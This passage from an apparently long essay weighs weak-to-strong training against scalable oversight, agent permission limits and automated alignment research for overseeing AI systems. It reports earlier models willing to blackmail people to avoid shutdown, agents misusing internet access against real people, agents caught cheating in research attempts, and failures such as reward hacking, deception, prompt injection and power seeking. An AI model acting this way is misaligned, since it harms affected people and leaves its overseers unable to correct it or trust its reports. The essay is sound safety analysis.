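But somebody still has to decide which permissions are safe before seeing how the agent uses them. The institute gave its agents internet access for a sensible reason and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Restricting permissions also prevents some useful work. For example, an agent that can't contact anyone can't negotiate with a supplier.

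Reversibility has similar limits. Anthropic's risk report sensibly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, since a deleted file can be restored from a backup and a leaked password can't be made secret again. But people can undo a change only after they notice it. The fourth incident in Anthropic's transcripts went unnoticed for about seven months, which is long enough for other people to build a great deal on top of a bad change.

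Narrow tasks can even create the problem they are meant to solve. In the sepsis experiment, nobody fixed the whole partly because the programmers stayed within their assigned parts, as developers usually want. Restricting permissions didn't help either in one of the shared settings, where personal assistants often placed a group's food order or booking before they had taken in another user's request, such as eating early because of medication. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 sessions and allowed only a lead agent to check out, the request survived in 47% of them, about the same as in a plain rerun (46%). When the software instead blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the request survived in 73%.

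Limits on agents work best against side effects outside the assigned task, like the attack on the open-source project, and do much less to prevent harm from the work itself. The sepsis teams were allowed to write the program, and no permission setting would have stopped it from sending sick patients home. Someone still has to judge the finished product, and if it is a million lines of code, they face the original problem of judging more than they can check.

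## What each view implies for weak-to-strong safety research

When models produce more than people can check, their developers can either improve the checking or train the models to behave well where the checking fails. How developers should divide their money and researchers between the two depends on how many harms people can recognize.

### If people can recognize most harms

On this view, most remaining failures come from careless labels, vague rules, users who get around safeguards, and reviewers who have too little time. Developers can address the first two in ordinary ways, by paying for better raters and by telling them whether to judge an answer's content, the act of giving it, or its consequences, so that they all mean the same thing by "harmful".

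Misuse is also mostly a problem of enforcement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, cites a 2025 study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial models. The developers already knew that they didn't want their models to do what the attackers got them to do. The report also says that established safety methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents.

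Making review cheaper is hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters got 62.5% of the questions right, and Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups and Claude made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

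Shi and colleagues also gave raters two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three answers with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On questions Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with its suggestions. They recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans unaided, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help.

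The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the drop. Ordinary people caught about nine in ten unsafe plans, which supports the view that much harm is easy to recognize. The results also suggest that a developer who adds an AI assistant to save reviewers' time could get worse reviews. Shi and colleagues tried software that chose between the human and AI answers instead, but on average it did no better than the more accurate of the two.

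Weak-to-strong training would still be useful on this view, mainly for honesty and research. A reviewer who knows that deleting patient records is harmful can't use that knowledge if an agent falsely reports that it only moved them. If the agent reports honestly, people can decide whether what it did was harmful. But raters often can't tell whether a technical report is true or whether an experiment supports its conclusion, so a strong student would have to overcome errors in their labels.

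### If they cannot

If experts can no longer judge harm, paying for better labels won't work because nobody can supply them. Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about safety research done by AI. They argue that training on human approval is not enough where human judgment is systematically wrong, and they see generalization and scalable oversight as the two leading candidates to replace it.

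Relying on generalization means training a model on a task people can check and hoping its good performance carries over to one they can't. Bowkis and colleagues call the first task a training proxy and the second the true task. For harmlessness, the proxy might be spotting sabotage in short programs, and the true task might be spotting it in programs too long for any team to read. Weak-to-strong training depends on similar generalization, but its training labels may also be wrong.

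Nobody can measure how well the training carried over without evaluating the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn to predict generalization from a detailed understanding of how it works or use scalable oversight to evaluate the true task. A developer might therefore need both weak-to-strong training to produce the model and scalable oversight to check a sample of its work.

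Scalable oversight is also unproven for this purpose. Many methods divide a hard judgment into easier ones, but some of those may still be too hard for people, and the results can be difficult to combine. For example, if ten studies conclude that a model is safe but all rely on the same mistaken theory, they provide little more evidence than one study would.

Researchers have to test these methods before anyone needs them, because the tests require somebody who knows the right answers. Specialists can supply those answers now, but if AI surpasses the specialists, the tests will no longer cover the most difficult harms. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, so that researchers know the answers but the model could not have memorized them.

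### Different harms may need different methods

Each view may be right about some harms and wrong about others. AI might produce new dual-use knowledge that people can't judge years before AI agents take actions that people can't judge. Each kind of harm also has a more direct remedy that competes with weak-to-strong training for money and attention.

For dual-use knowledge, the main alternative to training on crowdworkers' labels is training on specialists' labels. If virologists already agree that an answer is dangerous, developers should use their labels instead of hoping that a model will infer the danger from crowdworkers' flawed ones. But specialists can't label a danger that none of them has noticed. For example, they could easily have missed that a proof about a logic problem would help speed up attacks on encryption. A model with deep knowledge of both fields might have made the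 connection. Researchers could test this by training a model on specialists' earlier verdicts and checking whether it flags results that later proved dangerous.

This plan conflicts with removing weapons-related material from training data, another safety measure, which Casper and Mindermann include among their priorities for biological security. A model that has never learned how to make a virus more contagious is less useful to a terrorist, but it is also worse at judging whether another model's answer would help one. Developers may need to filter the data for models they release openly and use a better-informed model, kept under tight security, as a reviewer.

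For manipulation, the main alternative is hindsight feedback, which made shopping advice much more honest in an experiment by Liang and colleagues. It doesn't cover harms that take decades, spread through society or leave the victim grateful for them. Casper and Mindermann recommend testing effects on mental health in real-world trials and releasing models gradually, as regulators do with new medicines, but such trials can miss harms that appear after they end.

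Weak-to-strong training would start with blatant manipulation, which outsiders can label reliably, and rely on the model to apply the same concept to subtler cases. The model might instead learn to avoid only the manipulation that outsiders notice. To test this, researchers could give chatbots secret instructions of varying subtlety, have people label the conversations, train a student model on those labels, and then check whether it detects secret instructions that people miss.

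For side effects, the main alternative is to limit what agents may do. A companion report to Casper and Mindermann's sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving each agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Developers can apply these limits now, without knowing whether an agent is trustworthy. But limits don't prevent harm from the work an agent is supposed to do, such as a hospital program that sends sick patients home. Harm of this kind is probably the best starting point for weak-to-strong experiments on harm, because researchers can plant flaws and score the student on them.

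### When to start

Suppose a developer must decide whether to start a weak-to-strong program for harmlessness now or wait until AI has clearly outrun its reviewers. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- There is a 20% chance that AI will outrun the reviewers. If it does, it will happen in four years.
- The research takes three years and costs $50 million.
- Each year in which the reviewers can't judge harm and no replacement is ready causes $100 million in damage.

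Starting the research now costs $50 million whatever happens, and the method is ready a year before anyone needs it. Waiting costs nothing if reviewers can always judge whether the AI's output is harmless. If they eventually can't, the developer pays $50 million for the research and suffers $300 million in damage while the research is under way. With a 20% chance of that outcome, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × $350 million = $70 million, so starting now is cheaper.

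| Change to the example | Start now | Wait | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50m | $70m | Start now |
| The chance is 10% | $50m | $35m | Wait |
| The research takes one year | $50m | $30m | Wait |
| The chance is 10%, but damage is $500m a year | $50m | $155m | Start now |
| The chance is 10%, but nobody notices the problem for two years | $50m | $55m | Start now |
| AI would outrun the reviewers in one year instead of four | $90m | $70m | Wait |

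More generally, starting now is cheaper when

p × D × s > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that AI outruns the reviewers, D is the damage per year, s is the number of years of damage that an early start prevents, and C is the cost of the research. In the original example, the two choices cost the same when p is about 14%. If the damage is $500 million a year, that figure falls to about 3%. Two people who put the chance at 5% and 50% would then both want to start now, so their disagreement about human competence wouldn't affect the decision.

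Waiting also works only if someone notices that the reviewers have fallen behind. Selecting for what passes review tends to leave the harms that reviewers miss, so it could plausibly take a long time for anyone to notice.

The last row shows that, perhaps surprisingly, delaying research does less harm when the danger is nearer. If the danger is one year away, research that takes three years would arrive two years late, so starting now rather than when the danger arrives prevents only one year of damage. With so little time, developers might do more good by spending the money on limits for agents, which they can impose immediately.

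This matters because some experts expect very rapid progress. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if developers didn't slow down. If the chance in the last row were one in three, both choices would cost about $117 million. But losing control of a superintelligence would do far more than $100 million of damage a year, so even research that might finish late could be worth starting.

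The example assumes that the research will work. If it had only a 50% chance of working, starting early in the original example would prevent $30 million of expected damage instead of $60 million, but would add $40 million in expected research costs, so waiting would be cheaper. Confidence in the research can therefore matter as much as the chance that people's judgment will fail.

### What organizations say and fund

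Leike, who has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, reported good progress on familiar problems in his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at misbehavior by agents, and Leike says such misbehavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. This is encouraging for harms that people can describe, but AISI's security test in July showed that a later Anthropic model could still misbehave in ways its developers had not expected.

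Leike was less positive about tasks that are hard to check. Anthropic's work on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025 without much progress, and he wasn't sure why. He compared overseeing models that people no longer understand to improving a score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust.

Leike's plan is to avoid facing this problem directly. Developers would build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, while people can still read and understand its work. That AI would then help work out how to align more powerful systems. He thinks weak-to-strong training is a suitable subject for such an AI because it has a score to improve, performance gap recovered (PGR).

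The founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit, doubt that AI companies' experiments will provide enough confidence before somebody trains a superintelligence. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. The founders want principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations that nobody controls. They plan to study scalable oversight together with the mathematics of how models learn, and to have AI do much of the work. They acknowledge that all their ideas could fail.

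Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a philanthropic grant for this work. The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need.

Governments are spending less. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, an international fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says over 800 applicants competed for the money. AISI lists weak-to-strong methods among the topics it wants researchers to study, but says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

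These announcements don't specify how much of the money will go to weak-to-strong training. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of only 2 to 20 full-time people worked on it. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the field is small for a problem that developers may need to solve within a few years.

### Automated research on ten known failures

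AI agents could make up for the shortage of human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one behavior at a time for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model with each one, and received scores on three to five public benchmarks.

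For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which favors methods that do well on every benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

| Behavior | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
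|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a loophole instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows is false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by an attacker | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence its writing | 60% |
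| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the behaviors, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, and none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

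In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. This was close to the 72% closed by Anthropic's full alignment training in the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model can evidently help align a stronger one, at least when the difference between them is small and an automated audit can detect the failures.

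There is some reason to hope that methods like these help with harms that no benchmark contains. For all ten behaviors, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models and generally reduced bad behavior in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once to get this result, because methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalize.

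But each hidden benchmark tested a behavior that the agents had already been told to correct. The results therefore don't show whether the agents can correct kinds of harm they haven't been told about. Chen and colleagues also warn that correcting one failure can make another worse, so we can't assume that progress on ten known harms will reduce an eleventh.

Researchers could test this more directly by hiding a whole category of harm from the agents. The agents would work on nine behaviors without knowing that the experiment included a tenth, and researchers would measure how the tenth changed. They could repeat this with each behavior hidden in turn. If the hidden behavior usually improved, that would be evidence that the training teaches something broader than the benchmarks. It would be weaker evidence about harms that people can't recognize, because people defined all ten behaviors.

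Chen and colleagues accept that without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to improve. They propose training a model to forecast new failures, using earlier generations of AI as practice. Given only what researchers knew about one generation, the forecaster would predict the problems that appeared in the next. This could give developers some warning, but they could train the forecaster only on failures they had already recognized.

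### Capability and circularity

Some critics think research on supervising stronger models mainly makes AI more capable. If a method lets weak supervisors train a model to do better work, a company can use that method to build products that nobody can oversee. Krueger makes this objection in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. Casper and Mindermann raise a similar concern about "safetywashing", using safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit.

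A commenter on Krueger's post replied that the danger comes mainly from building very capable models, whatever tasks people give them. If developers build such models anyway and can train them only on measurable results, the models may learn to manipulate the measurements. The commenter would rather stop developers from building dangerously capable models than discourage people from learning to align them. Krueger thought developers could agree both to limit the size of models and to avoid training them for complicated tasks.

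Another commenter argued that companies will do this research once it becomes practical, because they want more capable models. That is plausible for coding or business advice, but less so for harms that customers can't see, since a company may lose no sales by ignoring them. The same commenter favored superhuman supervision for specific human values, such as wellbeing. Weak-to-strong research on harmlessness could qualify if researchers checked what else their methods improved. A method that raises accuracy equally on judging harm and on unrelated tasks probably improves capability in general.

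Krueger worried more that trusting a new system because an AI assistant approved it is circular. Developers might say that an earlier one had approved that assistant, but the chain has to start with a system that people have good reason to trust without an AI's approval, and Krueger didn't think anyone had built one. Casper and Mindermann also call the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap.

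Leike would start the chain with a system whose work people can still understand. This is a reasonable first step, but the argument by Bowkis and colleagues shows how the next steps could fail even if that first system is honest, because it could make mistakes that people overlook and its successors could build on them.

Weak-to-strong training can avoid part of the problem because its supervisor can be a person, or a model too simple to deceive anyone. The circularity returns if developers' only evidence that the strong student learned the right lesson comes from another AI that they haven't verified. Tests built from planted flaws, or from flaws discovered only much later, can avoid this because researchers know the right answers without trusting either model. But the tests provide this evidence only for the kinds of harm they include, and developers would still be relying on generalization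 for the rest.
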